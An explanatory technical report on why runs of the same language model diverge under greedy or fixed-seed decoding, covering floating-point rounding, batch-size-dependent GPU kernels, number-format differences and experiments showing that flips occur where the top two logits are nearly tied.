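# Why runs of the same language model diverge at uncertain tokens and in long reasoning, and what this means for testing hard cases

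## Why can one model give different answers to the same prompt?

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it. The same model will often give different answers to the same prompt. Some of this variation is deliberate, because most chat services choose words at random from among the likely ones. But even with random selection turned off, the text can differ from one run to the next, where a run is one complete generation from a prompt. Engineers call this nondeterminism. It matters to anyone who tests models, because a behaviour that appears in one run may be missing from the next.

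### From prompt to text

Models handle text as tokens, units that are a word or part of a word. At each step the model takes in the prompt plus every token it has produced so far, and computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The name for such a score is a logit. Vocabularies are large: Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give a range of 32,000 to 152,000 entries. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, the probability of token $i$ is

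$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Suppose only two tokens are serious candidates, with logits of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 73% and 27%. At 0.5 they are 88% and 12%, and at 2 they are 62% and 38%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) points out that temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution but never reorders it, so the most likely token is the same at every temperature.

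With the temperature above zero, the software draws the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities. It uses a pseudorandom number generator, which produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed, so the same seed and the same probabilities should give the same draws. Differences between runs that come from different draws are called sampling variation.

A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so software treats it as an instruction to skip the draw and take the token with the highest logit. This is greedy decoding. In symbols, the token at step $t$ is

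$$y_t = \arg\max_v z_t(v)$$

where $v$ ranges over the vocabulary. On paper nothing random remains.

The software adds each token it chooses to the input for the next step, whatever method it uses to choose. One different token therefore changes the logits at every later step, and two runs that differ at one token may never converge again. The divergence point is the position of the first token that differs between the runs.

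### Why the order of addition matters

If greedy decoding has no random step, the differences have to come from the arithmetic. Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a limited number of significant digits and round off the rest. BF16 and FP16 each use 16 bits per number, and FP32 uses 32. The mantissa, the part that holds the significant digits, has 7 bits in BF16, 10 in FP16 and 23 in FP32. The next number above 1 that each format can hold is about 1.0078 in BF16, 1.00098 in FP16 and 1.00000012 in FP32.

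Rounding after every operation breaks a rule that everyone learns at school, that $(a+b)+c$ equals $a+(b+c)$. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate the failure with three numbers. Take $a = 0.0027$, $b = 0.0016$ and $c = 1$, and work in BF16:

- $(a+b)+c$: the two small numbers add up to 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which lies closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the result rounds up to 1.0078.
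- $a+(b+c)$: adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1.0016, which rounds back down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

In FP32, both orders give the same answer for these three numbers. More digits make such disagreements smaller and rarer but don't eliminate them. Another of the paper's examples, with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, gives different answers in the two orders even in FP32.

A language model performs enormous numbers of additions like these, because multiplying matrices means multiplying pairs of numbers and summing the products. The rounding errors end up in the logits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured them on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, by comparing the gap between the two highest logits when the model processed a text alone and alongside others. The smallest non-zero change in that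 gap was 0.0625 in BF16, 0.0078 in FP16 and about one millionth in FP32. The BF16 value is 8 ($2^3$) times the FP16 value, which is 8,192 ($2^{13}$) times the FP32 value, as expected from the formats' mantissa lengths.

A shift of 0.06 in a logit usually leaves the text unchanged. It changes the text only where the top-two margin, the difference between the two highest logits, is about that small.

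### Why other people's requests matter

If a computer adds the same numbers in the same order every time, it makes the same rounding errors and produces the same text. Rounding can make runs differ only if the order of addition changes.

A graphics processor (GPU) splits a sum among many cores that work at once. The standard GPU routines, or kernels, that produce a model's next token combine the cores' partial sums in a fixed order. Horace He and his colleagues argued in September 2025, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, that parallelism is therefore not the actual cause of the differing answers, though it had been the usual explanation for years. That explanation assumed that each core adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change from run to run. GPUs can add this way, using an operation called atomic add, but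 the ordinary computation of the next token does not need it. When He and his colleagues multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times in BF16, the results matched to the last bit every time. On this account, a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will return exactly the same outputs.

Other engineers broadly agree. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) also states that the kernels in this part of the computation use no atomic additions. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) calls such additions "uncommon", which is probably the safer wording, given how many kernels are in use. Some papers still give the older account. Thinking Machines Lab quoted a sentence from Yuan and colleagues as a typical statement of it, and Fu and colleagues still list thread scheduling among the causes. Neither team's measurements depend on that account, since both teams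 varied the batch size or the hardware on purpose.

The other requests processed alongside a prompt change from run to run. Running a model for one user at a time wastes most of a GPU's capacity, so servers group requests from many users into a batch and compute the next token for all of them together. Requests join and leave between tokens, so the batch size can change many times during a single answer. Kernels divide up the work differently depending on that size, which can change the order in which they add numbers. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example with a row of four numbers and two processors. When the row is alone in the batch, the kernel splits it to keep both processors busy and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. When there are four rows, each processor has whole rows to work on, and the kernel adds the same row from left to right, as $((a+b)+c)+d$. The two sums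 are mathematically equal, but rounding can make their last digits differ.

Bao and colleagues found the same pattern in real code, where one kernel uses the batch size to calculate how many pieces to split a sum into. Other users' requests affect the answer only through their number and length, which change how the kernel divides its work, and not through their text. The machine is therefore deterministic to an operator who can see every request, but not to a user who can't see the others.

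Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested this account by feeding Qwen2.5-0.5B the same texts one at a time and then in batches of 32. When they ran the texts one at a time twice, the top-ranked next token was the same at all 32,640 positions. In FP16, batching changed the top-ranked token at 62 positions (0.19%). That rate is small for any one token but not negligible over an answer of a thousand tokens.

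Their results also show that testing a system at only one text length or batch size can miss the problem. In BF16, none of the batch sizes they tried changed the gap between the top two logits for texts of 512 tokens. For texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed it at more than half of all positions, while batches of 32 changed it at none.

Batch size is the main cause on a busy server, but not the only one. *Vosti* (2026), a proposal for verifying deterministic inference, adds other methods that servers use to save time: cutting a long prompt into chunks, reusing stored results from an earlier request that began the same way, and speculative decoding, in which the server computes several candidate tokens ahead and then checks them. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Each sub-network can have limited capacity, so the other requests in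 the batch can affect which ones a token passes through (*DiFR*, 2025).

### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

The best-known demonstration comes from the same Thinking Machines Lab post. The team gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

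All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The runs produced 80 different texts, none of which appeared more than 78 times, so the 992 runs must have split again later.

The team then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size and run more slowly as a result. All 1,000 texts came out identical. This is stronger evidence than the first half of the experiment, because some differences should have remained if the 80 texts had been caused by random draws or by threads elsewhere in the system finishing in an unpredictable order.

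The experiment covers one prompt and one model, and the prompt has no single right answer. It shows that the effect exists in a model far larger than most of those in the later token-level studies, but not how often the effect occurs or how often it would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The first split, between Queens and New York City, is harmless because both statements are true.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. SGLang is a widely used program for running models on servers. Each test consisted of 50 trials in which the batch around a prompt varied. The tests produced between 1 and 18 distinct outputs each in SGLang's normal mode, and exactly 1 each in its deterministic mode.

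### Four different comparisons

"The model gave different answers" can describe four quite different experiments, and the literature often runs them together.

| Comparison | What changes between runs | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | The random draws, at a temperature above zero | Batch, hardware, number format |
| Different server load | The size and make-up of the batch | Seed or greedy decoding, hardware, number format |
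| Different hardware or GPU count | The type of GPU, or how many GPUs share the model | Seed or greedy decoding, batch, number format |
| Different number formats | BF16 in one run and FP16 in the other, for example | Seed or greedy decoding, batch, hardware |

Only the first row measures sampling variation. The second and third measure numerical nondeterminism, where the computation is meant to be the same but the rounding differs. GPU type matters because different chips round intermediate results differently and use different kernels. The number of GPUs matters because a model too big or too slow for one chip is spread across several, each of which computes part of a sum. Using four chips instead of two changes the partial sums, which can change the rounding.

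The fourth row describes what this report calls cross-format divergence, which can occur even when repeated runs in each format are identical. Du and colleagues set up their software so that repeated runs matched bit for bit within BF16 and within FP16, but the BF16 and FP16 texts still differed for many prompts. A user whose requests always go to one server in one format will never see this difference. It arises when two servers run the same model in different formats, or when an auditor replays a logged conversation on another machine in a different format.

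Several of the main studies fit one row of the table. Fu and colleagues used a single GPU and BF16 throughout, and ran each test question 50 times alongside other questions in batches of 2 to 16, so they compared server loads. Gond and colleagues also compared loads by running 350 requests one at a time, then sending the same requests again at six per second.

The often-cited study by Yuan and colleagues is harder to classify because its main figures for greedy decoding combine the effects of server load and hardware. They give the spread across 12 setups, which used two types of GPU, in groups of two or four, with batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. A later part of the paper varies these three factors separately. The team also repeated everything in BF16, FP16 and FP32. This shows how stable each format is across setups, but not how far a BF16 run departs from an FP16 run, which is what Du and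 colleagues measured.

Fixing the seed does not always remove sampling variation. LMSYS found that PyTorch's standard sampling function is itself nondeterministic under batching, and had to replace it with one that ties the random numbers to each request's seed. Two runs with the same seed on a busy server may therefore differ in their logits (numerical variation), in their random draws (sampling variation), or in both. Runs with different seeds on such a server are also subject to both kinds of variation, and the outputs alone do not show which was responsible for a difference.

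A remedy for one kind of difference does not fix the others. Zhao and colleagues prove that their system returns the same tokens whatever other requests are running, but only on a fixed setup. The guarantee does not extend to other GPU architectures, kernel versions or number formats, or to a different split of the model across GPUs.

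## Why does a rounding error change some tokens and not others?

Rounding errors shift the logits throughout a generation, but under greedy decoding they change the text only if they give a different token the highest logit.

### The flip condition

Du and colleagues state exactly when that happens. Take one step, with all earlier text identical, and compute the logits in two setups, for example two batch sizes or two number formats. Let $z(v)$ be the logit of token $v$ in one setup and $\hat{z}(v)$ its logit in the other. Write $\Delta z(v) = \hat{z}(v) - z(v)$ for the change, and let $v_1$ be the token with the highest $z$. If each setup has a single highest logit, the two setups choose different tokens if and only if some other token $v$ satisfies

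$$\Delta z(v) - \Delta z(v_1) > z(v_1) - z(v)$$

The left side is how much $v$ gains on the leader, and the right side is the leader's original lead. The choice changes when some $\hat{z}(v)$ exceeds $\hat{z}(v_1)$, and writing each $\hat{z}$ as $z + \Delta z$ and rearranging gives the inequality. In an exact tie, the software uses a fixed rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary.

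Suppose the leading token has a logit of 20.00 and the runner-up has 19.95. If both logits rise by 0.5, the choice stays the same, even though the change is ten times the margin. If the leading token's logit falls by 0.03 and the runner-up's rises by 0.03, the runner-up gains 0.06 and takes the lead. If the leading token's logit instead rises by 0.03 and the runner-up's falls by 0.03, the margin grows to 0.11.

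Under this condition, any token can move into first place, but a lower-ranked token needs a larger error to do so. Du and colleagues tested whether the second-ranked token is the one that matters, using the open model TinyLlama-1.1B on 100 school maths problems. They recomputed the final logits in FP32 at steps with a margin below 0.001. The share of problems for which the BF16 and FP16 runs produced identical text rose from 41% to 63%. Recomputing the logits of only the top two tokens worked as well as recomputing all 32,000.

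*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) examined token flips caused by batching. In four ordinary chat models, the token chosen in the other setup was among the top two in at least 94% of flips, and always among the top three. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to write long reasoning chains, only 70% were in the top two, and about a tenth ranked below 50th. A small disturbance can't explain the lowest-ranked alternatives unless dozens of tokens were nearly tied.

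Checking the condition requires both sets of logits, and a server that runs a prompt once has only one. A cruder rule needs only a limit on the size of the changes. If no logit moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the top logit can fall by at most $\varepsilon$ and any other can rise by at most $\varepsilon$, so the top token stays the same if its margin over the second exceeds $2\varepsilon$. Chu and colleagues start from this bound to decide which steps their system should recheck. The bound is pessimistic because the largest change among tens of thousands of logits rarely falls on one of the top two.

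Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty use the same factor of two when they train models to have wider margins, but their definitions don't seem to require it. They measured changes in the gap between the top two logits, which already include the movement of both logits. A gap larger than the biggest change would therefore be enough to keep the second logit below the first.

### The disturbance is similar at every step

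Du and colleagues estimate that switching TinyLlama from BF16 to FP16 changes each logit by about 0.026 (root mean square). If the changes to two logits were independent, the gap between them would typically change by $\sqrt{2}$ times as much, or about 0.037. They call this estimate heuristic because the real changes are not independent.

One rule predicts a flip whenever the measured change in the gap exceeds the smaller of the two setups' margins. It classified 88% of steps correctly in TinyLlama and 89% in Qwen2.5-3B, where always giving the more common answer would have scored 63% and 55%. The rule ignores the direction of the change, so it also predicts flips at steps where the gap widened, which probably accounts for some of its errors.

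Rounding errors seem to be about the same size whether or not the token flips. In TinyLlama, the gap changed by an average of 0.039 at steps where the two formats chose different tokens and 0.036 at steps where they agreed. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested nine possible predictors of the size of batch-induced changes in Qwen2.5-0.5B, including the number format, batch size, position in the text and the entropy of the model's predictions. Only the number format had a large effect. The other eight each made a difference of at most about 30%, and the changes were slightly smaller at uncertain steps. Fu and colleagues, who worked with larger models, also found that the logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. Uncertain steps are therefore more likely to flip because their margins can be small, not because the rounding errors there are larger.

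An average such as 0.037 doesn't show how uneven the changes are. In a 16-bit format, a logit either stays the same or changes by at least one step. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's BF16 test, about half of the changes in the gap were exactly zero, because the underlying error was smaller than a step and rounding removed it. About one in a thousand was six steps or more. The FP16 results had the same pattern when measured in FP16's smaller steps.

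The flip condition also explains why two plausible remedies fail. Lowering the temperature doesn't prevent flips in greedy decoding, because it multiplies the margin and the disturbance by the same factor. Rounding the logits to the nearest 0.001 before comparing them doesn't prevent flips either, because the typical change is about 26 times that size, too large for the rounding to remove. Du and colleagues predicted both failures and then confirmed them by experiment.

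### From logits to probabilities

Papers on this subject often report probabilities, and the same change in the logits can have a large or a negligible effect on those. With only two candidates, and at a temperature of 1, softmax reduces to a function called the sigmoid. If $d$ is the leader's logit minus its rival's, the leader's probability is

$$p = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

and a small change in $d$ changes $p$ at the rate

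$$\frac{dp}{dd} = p(1-p)$$

This rate is highest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.25, and approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The table shows the effect of changing the logit difference by 0.037 from several starting points.

| Leader's probability | Change in probability | Logit change needed for a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 points | any, in the right direction |
| 60% | 0.89 points | 0.41 |
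| 75% | 0.69 points | 1.10 |
| 90% | 0.33 points | 2.20 |
| 99% | 0.04 points | 4.60 |

Fu and colleagues found that probabilities varied noticeably in the middle of the range and hardly at all near 0 and 1, which they attribute to this property of softmax.

But a token can be hard to flip even when its probability moves easily. At 60%, the probability moves almost as much as at 50%, yet a flip would require a change 11 times larger than the typical one. The last column is the one that matters for greedy decoding.

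### "Know" or "have"

Yuan and colleagues list the five most probable tokens at a point where two greedy BF16 runs on the same question diverged. One run continued with "know" and the other with "have".

| Token | Run that chose "know" | Run that chose "have" |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |
| 'm | 2.47% | 2.63% |
| 've | 0.49% | 0.52% |

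In the run that chose "know", that token led by nearly six percentage points, but the gap between the logits was small. At a temperature of 1, the gap between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and $\ln(0.4975/0.4391)$ is about 0.125. In BF16, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. If the logits lay in that range, "know" was ahead by the smallest amount the format can express there.

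One step is also enough to explain the other run. If the logit of "know" is 0.125 lower and the other logits stay the same, softmax gives 46.6% for both "know" and "have", 3.4% for "need", 2.6% for "'m" and 0.5% for "'ve". These match the printed values to within about 0.02 percentage points.

This reconstruction is arithmetic on the published probabilities, and Yuan and colleagues do not claim it. It doesn't quite match the figure, which has "have" ahead by 0.01 points, while an exact tie should give equal probabilities. That difference is far less than one BF16 step at that size and may come from rounding in a later calculation.

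### Low confidence, high entropy and small margins

People often describe the fragile steps as the ones where the model is "uncertain". That word can refer to three different quantities:

- **Confidence** is the probability of the most likely token.
- **Entropy** measures how widely the probability is spread over the whole vocabulary. The formula is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.
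- **The top-two margin** depends only on the two leading tokens. At a temperature of 1 it equals $\ln(p_1/p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their probabilities.

They can point in opposite directions, as these three invented distributions show.

| Distribution | Confidence | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 98%, one at 2% | 98% | 0.1 bits | 3.89 |
| One token at 30%, 35 tokens at 2% each | 30% | 4.5 bits | 2.71 |
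| Tokens at 50%, 49% and 1% | 50% | 1.1 bits | 0.02 |

The distribution with a 30% leader is the most uncertain of the three by both confidence and entropy. Greedy decoding would still choose the same token almost every time, because a rival would have to gain 2.71 on the leader, about 73 times the typical change of 0.037. This might happen where a sentence could continue in many ways but one is the most usual. The distribution with tokens at 50% and 49% has a quarter of the entropy, but a typical change could switch which token greedy decoding chooses.

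High confidence rules out a small margin. If the top token has probability $p_1$, no rival can have more than $1-p_1$, so the margin is at least $\ln(p_1/(1-p_1))$. A change of 0.037 in the margin therefore cannot displace a top token whose probability is above 51%. Low-confidence tokens can still have large margins, so a list of them will include nearly all the fragile steps along with many safe ones.

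Chu and colleagues provide some evidence that real flips look like the 50–49 case. They counted the tokens with logits within 0.25 of the highest, including the top token. In each of five models, the average count was between 1.8 and 2.2 at steps that flipped and below 1.1 at steps that didn't. A typical flip is therefore between two tokens.

### Sampling with a fixed seed

When the temperature is above zero, a rounding error can change a token even if no logits are nearly tied. The simplest sampling method divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then draws a number in that range and returns the token whose interval contains it. The same seed gives the same number, but rounding can still move the boundaries, and the token changes if the number ends up in a different interval.

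Suppose that two tokens have probabilities of 75% and 25%, so the boundary is at 0.75. A change of 0.037 in the logit difference can move it to 0.757. If the draw is 0.753, the software returns the 25% token before the change and the 75% token after it. About 0.7% of draws fall in the strip that has changed hands. With two candidates, this share is the change in probability itself, which for a small logit change $\delta$ at temperature $T$ is approximately

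$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\delta}{T}$$

Here $p$ is the probability after temperature is applied. The sensitivity $p(1-p)$, which doesn't matter for greedy decoding, now determines the risk. Under greedy decoding, the token can change only at the few steps where the margin is very small, and a disturbance in the right direction is certain to change it there. Fixed-seed sampling can produce a different token at any step with more than one plausible candidate, but the chance at each step is usually below 1%. Fu and colleagues conclude from the variation in their probabilities that nondeterminism probably has a real effect on sampled text, though they did not measure sampled text directly.

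According to *DiFR*, most server software uses another method, Gumbel-max sampling. The software uses the seed to draw a random number $g_i$ for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It then returns the token with the highest value of $z_i + T g_i$, which selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. Two runs with the same seed add the same random numbers, so Du and colleagues' flip condition applies to these noisy scores as it does to plain logits. The noise can bring a 25% token almost level with a 75% one, and a rounding error can then change which one is selected.

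Both methods carry the same risk with two candidates, but *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) explains that they differ with a full vocabulary. When the intervals are in vocabulary order, each one starts at the sum of the probabilities of all the tokens before it, so tiny changes to thousands of unlikely tokens can add up and shift the boundaries of the likely ones. Under Gumbel-max, a change to one logit affects only that token's score.

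The paper measured the difference in reinforcement learning, where one program generates text and another recomputes the probabilities for training. With the final layer in BF16, the programs disagreed on 3.7% of sampled tokens under the interval method and 1.6% under Gumbel-max. With BF16, no sampling method could have brought the rate below 1.2%, the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities (half the sum of their absolute differences). Moving the final layer to FP32 reduced the two rates to 2.2% and 0.9%. These rates may all be higher than on a single server, because the results of two programs may differ more than those of one program run at different batch sizes.

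## What have measurements shown about where runs part?

If rounding errors are about the same size at every step, runs should diverge where the margin between the top two tokens is small. Du and colleagues tested this by recording the margins at the tokens where BF16 and FP16 runs diverged. Fu and colleagues measured how far token probabilities move when the rest of the batch changes, which shows where the chosen token could flip but not where it did.

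### Fifty runs of each question

Fu and colleagues drew ten questions at random from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and asked each model to answer with an explanation. They ran each question 50 times in every setting, with other MMLU questions filling batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The main comparison used four open models (Gemma3-12B, Llama3.2-11B, Qwen3-VL-8B and a DeepSeek reasoning model based on Qwen3-8B) and four accelerators (Nvidia's A100, H200 and RTX A6000, and Huawei's Ascend 910).

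At each step, they recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens. For each token, they calculated the standard deviation and range (highest minus lowest) of its probability over the 50 runs. With 50 runs, the standard deviation has a standard error of about 10%.

The comparison stopped as soon as any of the 50 runs chose a different token. After that, the runs continue different texts, so their probabilities differ for reasons unrelated to rounding. In the Feynman example, "York" is almost certain to follow "New" and very unlikely to follow "Queens". Stopping early keeps such differences out of the results, but the later parts of long answers contribute little because the earliest departure ends the comparison for all 50 runs.

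The probability of about 90% of the candidates varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because many candidates had probabilities close to zero and so had almost no room to vary. Roughly 90% had an average probability below 0.1, since one or two tokens usually have nearly all the probability.

The candidates' probabilities varied negligibly near 0 and 1 and markedly in between, from about 0.2 to 0.8 according to the results section and 0.1 to 0.9 according to the abstract. The logits varied by similar amounts throughout. Rounding is enough to explain even the larger shifts in probability. Near 50%, a shift of 5 percentage points requires a change of 0.2 in the gap between two logits, which is less than two BF16 steps if the logits lie between 16 and 32. Greedy decoding changes its choice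 only when candidates are nearly tied, so in most of the sensitive range this variation would not affect it.

The pattern was similar across all four accelerators and all four models, with slightly less variation in Llama3.2-11B. Fu and colleagues conclude that if one model's benchmark scores are less stable than another's, the likely reason is that it has more close choices or writes longer answers. They also suggest that the probabilities from a single run could show how prone a model is to flips, without repeating the run many times, but they didn't check this against actual flips.

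### The margins at the divergence points

Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama-1.1B on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, once in the BF16 number format and once in FP16. Both runs used greedy decoding on the same type of GPU (an A10G), one prompt at a time, with a limit of 256 tokens. Repeating a run in the same format gave identical text, so any difference came from the change of format. The two formats gave different texts for 59 of the 100 problems. On two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, the figures were 64 and 70.

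Many runs diverged early. Outside the Qwen family of models, the median divergence point was between 34 and 50 tokens into the answer, although some runs matched for more than 200 tokens.

In 30 of the 59 GSM8K problems, the top two BF16 logits were exactly equal at the point of divergence. Such ties are common because BF16 values are widely spaced. Between 8 and 16, for example, neighbouring values are 0.0625 apart, so two logits that differ by less than that will often round to the same number. FP16 values are spaced eight times more finely, so the two logits usually remain distinct. The BF16 run then follows its tie-breaking rule while the FP16 run takes the higher logit, and the two choices should match about half the time. A similar number of ties therefore probably occurred without causing a divergence.

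The paper gives several figures for the typical margin, and they come from different measurements:

| Measurement | Diverging prompts | Agreeing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plot of the margins at the step examined | median about 0.00001, with 30 of 59 exactly zero | median about 5.9 |
| Trace of the error through the layers | 0.039 | 5.733 |
| Analysis of the direction of the error | mean 0.015, median 0 | mean 3.93, median 2.69 |

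An agreeing prompt has no divergence point, so the researchers have to choose another step to measure, and the result depends on their choice. The trace used a random step from each agreeing prompt. Du and colleagues say that the trace and the direction analysis covered different sets of steps, which would explain why the figures 5.733 and 2.69 are so far apart. At the first token of an answer, the average margin was only 0.70.

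If 30 of the 59 margins for the diverging prompts are zero, the median must be zero. The plot probably uses 0.00001 in place of zero because a logarithmic axis cannot show zero. An appendix lists 0.039 as a median, but it can't be the median of these margins. It may be a mean, or it may describe other steps, since the trace reproduced the flip in only 58% of the diverging prompts.

The paper reports that margins were 150 or 260 times larger at agreeing steps than at diverging steps, depending on the measurement. These ratios are weak evidence for the theory because the diverging steps are in the sample only because a token flipped there, and a small disturbance can only flip a token with a small margin. The comparison would give a large ratio even if the theory were only roughly right. A harder test is whether the margins at the flips were small compared with the disturbance.

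### The 29 flips that were not ties

Du and colleagues set a margin threshold of 0.001. The margin exceeded this at 29 of the 59 divergence points, and they describe those margins as "already decisive". If that were so, nearly half the divergences would contradict the claim that runs diverge where the margin is small.

But their own numbers suggest that the 29 flips without exact ties also happened at close calls. A mean margin of 0.015 over 59 prompts gives a total of about 0.89. The 30 ties add nothing to that total, so the other 29 margins average about 0.03, assuming that both analyses covered the same prompts. That is slightly less than the typical change in the gap between two logits, which was about 0.037. A few margins could be larger than the average, but none can exceed the total of about 0.9, which is still well below the median of 2.69 for agreeing prompts.

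For logits above 2, the smallest non-zero gap in BF16 is about 0.016, so a gate at 0.001 catches almost nothing except exact ties. This explains why Du and colleagues saw little change in their results when they moved the gate anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.01.

Seventeen of the 29 other flips came more than 50 tokens into the answer, compared with 9 of the 30 ties. Most of the 29 also depended on the model's cache, the store of intermediate results for earlier tokens that it reuses at each new step. The cache carries each format's rounding errors forward. When Du and colleagues recomputed the diverging step from scratch in both formats, the disagreement disappeared in 20 of the 29 flips, compared with 5 of the 30 ties.

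### Error inside the network

In Du and colleagues' measurements of TinyLlama, the prompts that diverged had, if anything, picked up slightly less rounding error on the way through the network than the prompts that agreed, so greater rounding error probably doesn't explain why they diverged. TinyLlama passes each token through 22 layers, which produce a list of numbers called the hidden state, and an output layer then turns the last hidden state into logits. The distance between the BF16 and FP16 hidden states at the last of the 22 layers was 1.02 for diverging prompts and 1.14 for agreeing ones.

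Only the part of the error that changes the gap between the top two tokens can make them swap places, so total error could be the wrong thing to measure. That part was also nearly the same, at 0.025 in diverging prompts and 0.026 in agreeing ones. Failing to find a difference among 100 prompts would prove little, so the team ran an equivalence test. It ruled out a difference larger than half a standard deviation in both TinyLlama (p = 0.014) and Qwen2.5-3B (p = 0.006).

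The team also applied the output layer to the hidden state after each earlier layer to see which token the model would have chosen there. At every layer up to the second-to-last, BF16 and FP16 had the same top token in at least 93% of prompts. At the second-to-last layer, the token eventually chosen already ranked first in 90% of the prompts where the two formats agreed, but in only 39% of those where they diverged. In the diverging prompts, the top tokens were still close going into the last layers.

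For the 34 prompts where the flip survived recomputation, the researchers put the FP16 hidden state into the BF16 run at one layer and let the rest of the calculation continue in BF16. This produced the FP16 token only about 36% of the time at the earlier layers, 65% at the last layer, and 71% after the final normalisation step, just before the output layer. The final stages matter most, but earlier error also has some influence, because otherwise the early swaps should have changed nothing. *PrecisionDiff* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) also compares BF16 with FP16 and, according to Du and colleagues, maps which components of a model are most sensitive to the choice of format.

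### What happened when the near-ties were repaired

Margins alone show only a correlation, so Du and colleagues tested the cause by changing how both runs chose tokens and counting the prompts for which the two texts then matched exactly.

| Change made to both runs | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 36% | 30% |
| Round all logits to the nearest 0.001 when the margin is below 0.001 | 41% | 36% | 30% |
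| Recompute the top 8 logits in FP32 when the margin is below 0.001 | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Recompute all logits in FP32 when the margin is below 0.001 | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Recompute all logits in FP32 at every step | 60% | 56% | 54% |
| Do all arithmetic in FP32, with weights stored in 16 bits | 88% | 88% | 89% |

The successful repair changes only the output layer. When two tokens are tied in BF16, the hidden state usually still contains enough information to separate them, but the BF16 logits don't. Repeating the last multiplication in FP32 recovers that information. The FP16 run also repeats the multiplication in FP32 when its top tokens are nearly tied, and because the two hidden states are nearly identical, both runs usually rank the tokens the same way. On GSM8K, the gate triggered the repair at the divergence points of 30 prompts, and 22 of these then produced matching texts. Those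 22 account for the whole rise in matching texts from 41% to 63%. The repair was applied at only about 1% of steps, which is strong evidence that those steps were causing the divergences.

Recomputing every step did slightly worse than recomputing only some. Du and colleagues attribute this to new divergences at steps where the runs had previously agreed. This is plausible where the margin is small but not zero, because both formats may have picked the same token by chance, and new logits computed from slightly different hidden states can break that agreement. The evidence from the table is thin, though, since the difference is only 3, 5 and 1 prompts in a hundred on the three sets of tasks. In a run of 200 prompts on a small reasoning model, recomputing every step also did worse, with a gain of 2.5 points instead of 6.5.

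Extending FP32 to the final normalisation step as well showed more clearly that added precision can reduce agreement, which fell from 63% to 44% on GSM8K. Changing part of the calculation introduces different rounding errors, which won't necessarily bring the two runs closer together. Doing everything in FP32 raised agreement to 88%. The other 12% of prompts still diverged because BF16 and FP16 round the same original weights to different stored values.

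The team then tested a larger disturbance by comparing a BF16 model with a copy that used FP8, an 8-bit format, in the output layer alone. The version of FP8 they used has only 3 mantissa bits, so its rounding errors are larger. If runs diverge when the disturbance exceeds the margin, larger errors should cause flips at larger margins, and they did. The median margin at the divergence point rose from zero to 0.0625 in TinyLlama and 0.125 in Qwen2.5-3B. The gate at 0.001 no longer helped, but a gate of 0.25, which caught about 4% of steps, raised the share of matching texts from 30% to 100% in TinyLlama and from 7% to 63% in Qwen2.5-3B.

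The repair has clear limits. When the team used FP8 in every linear layer of TinyLlama, 90% of prompts diverged and the repair recovered only 1 point, even with a wide gate. Its success with BF16 and FP16 also varied between models and GPUs:

| Model | GPU | Matching texts before | Matching texts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | A10G | 41% | 63% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | A100 | 39% | 51% |
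| Llama-3.2-3B | A10G | 31% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | A10G | 18% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | L4 | 30% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | A10G | 51% | 59% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | A10G | 34% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | A10G | 0% | 0% |

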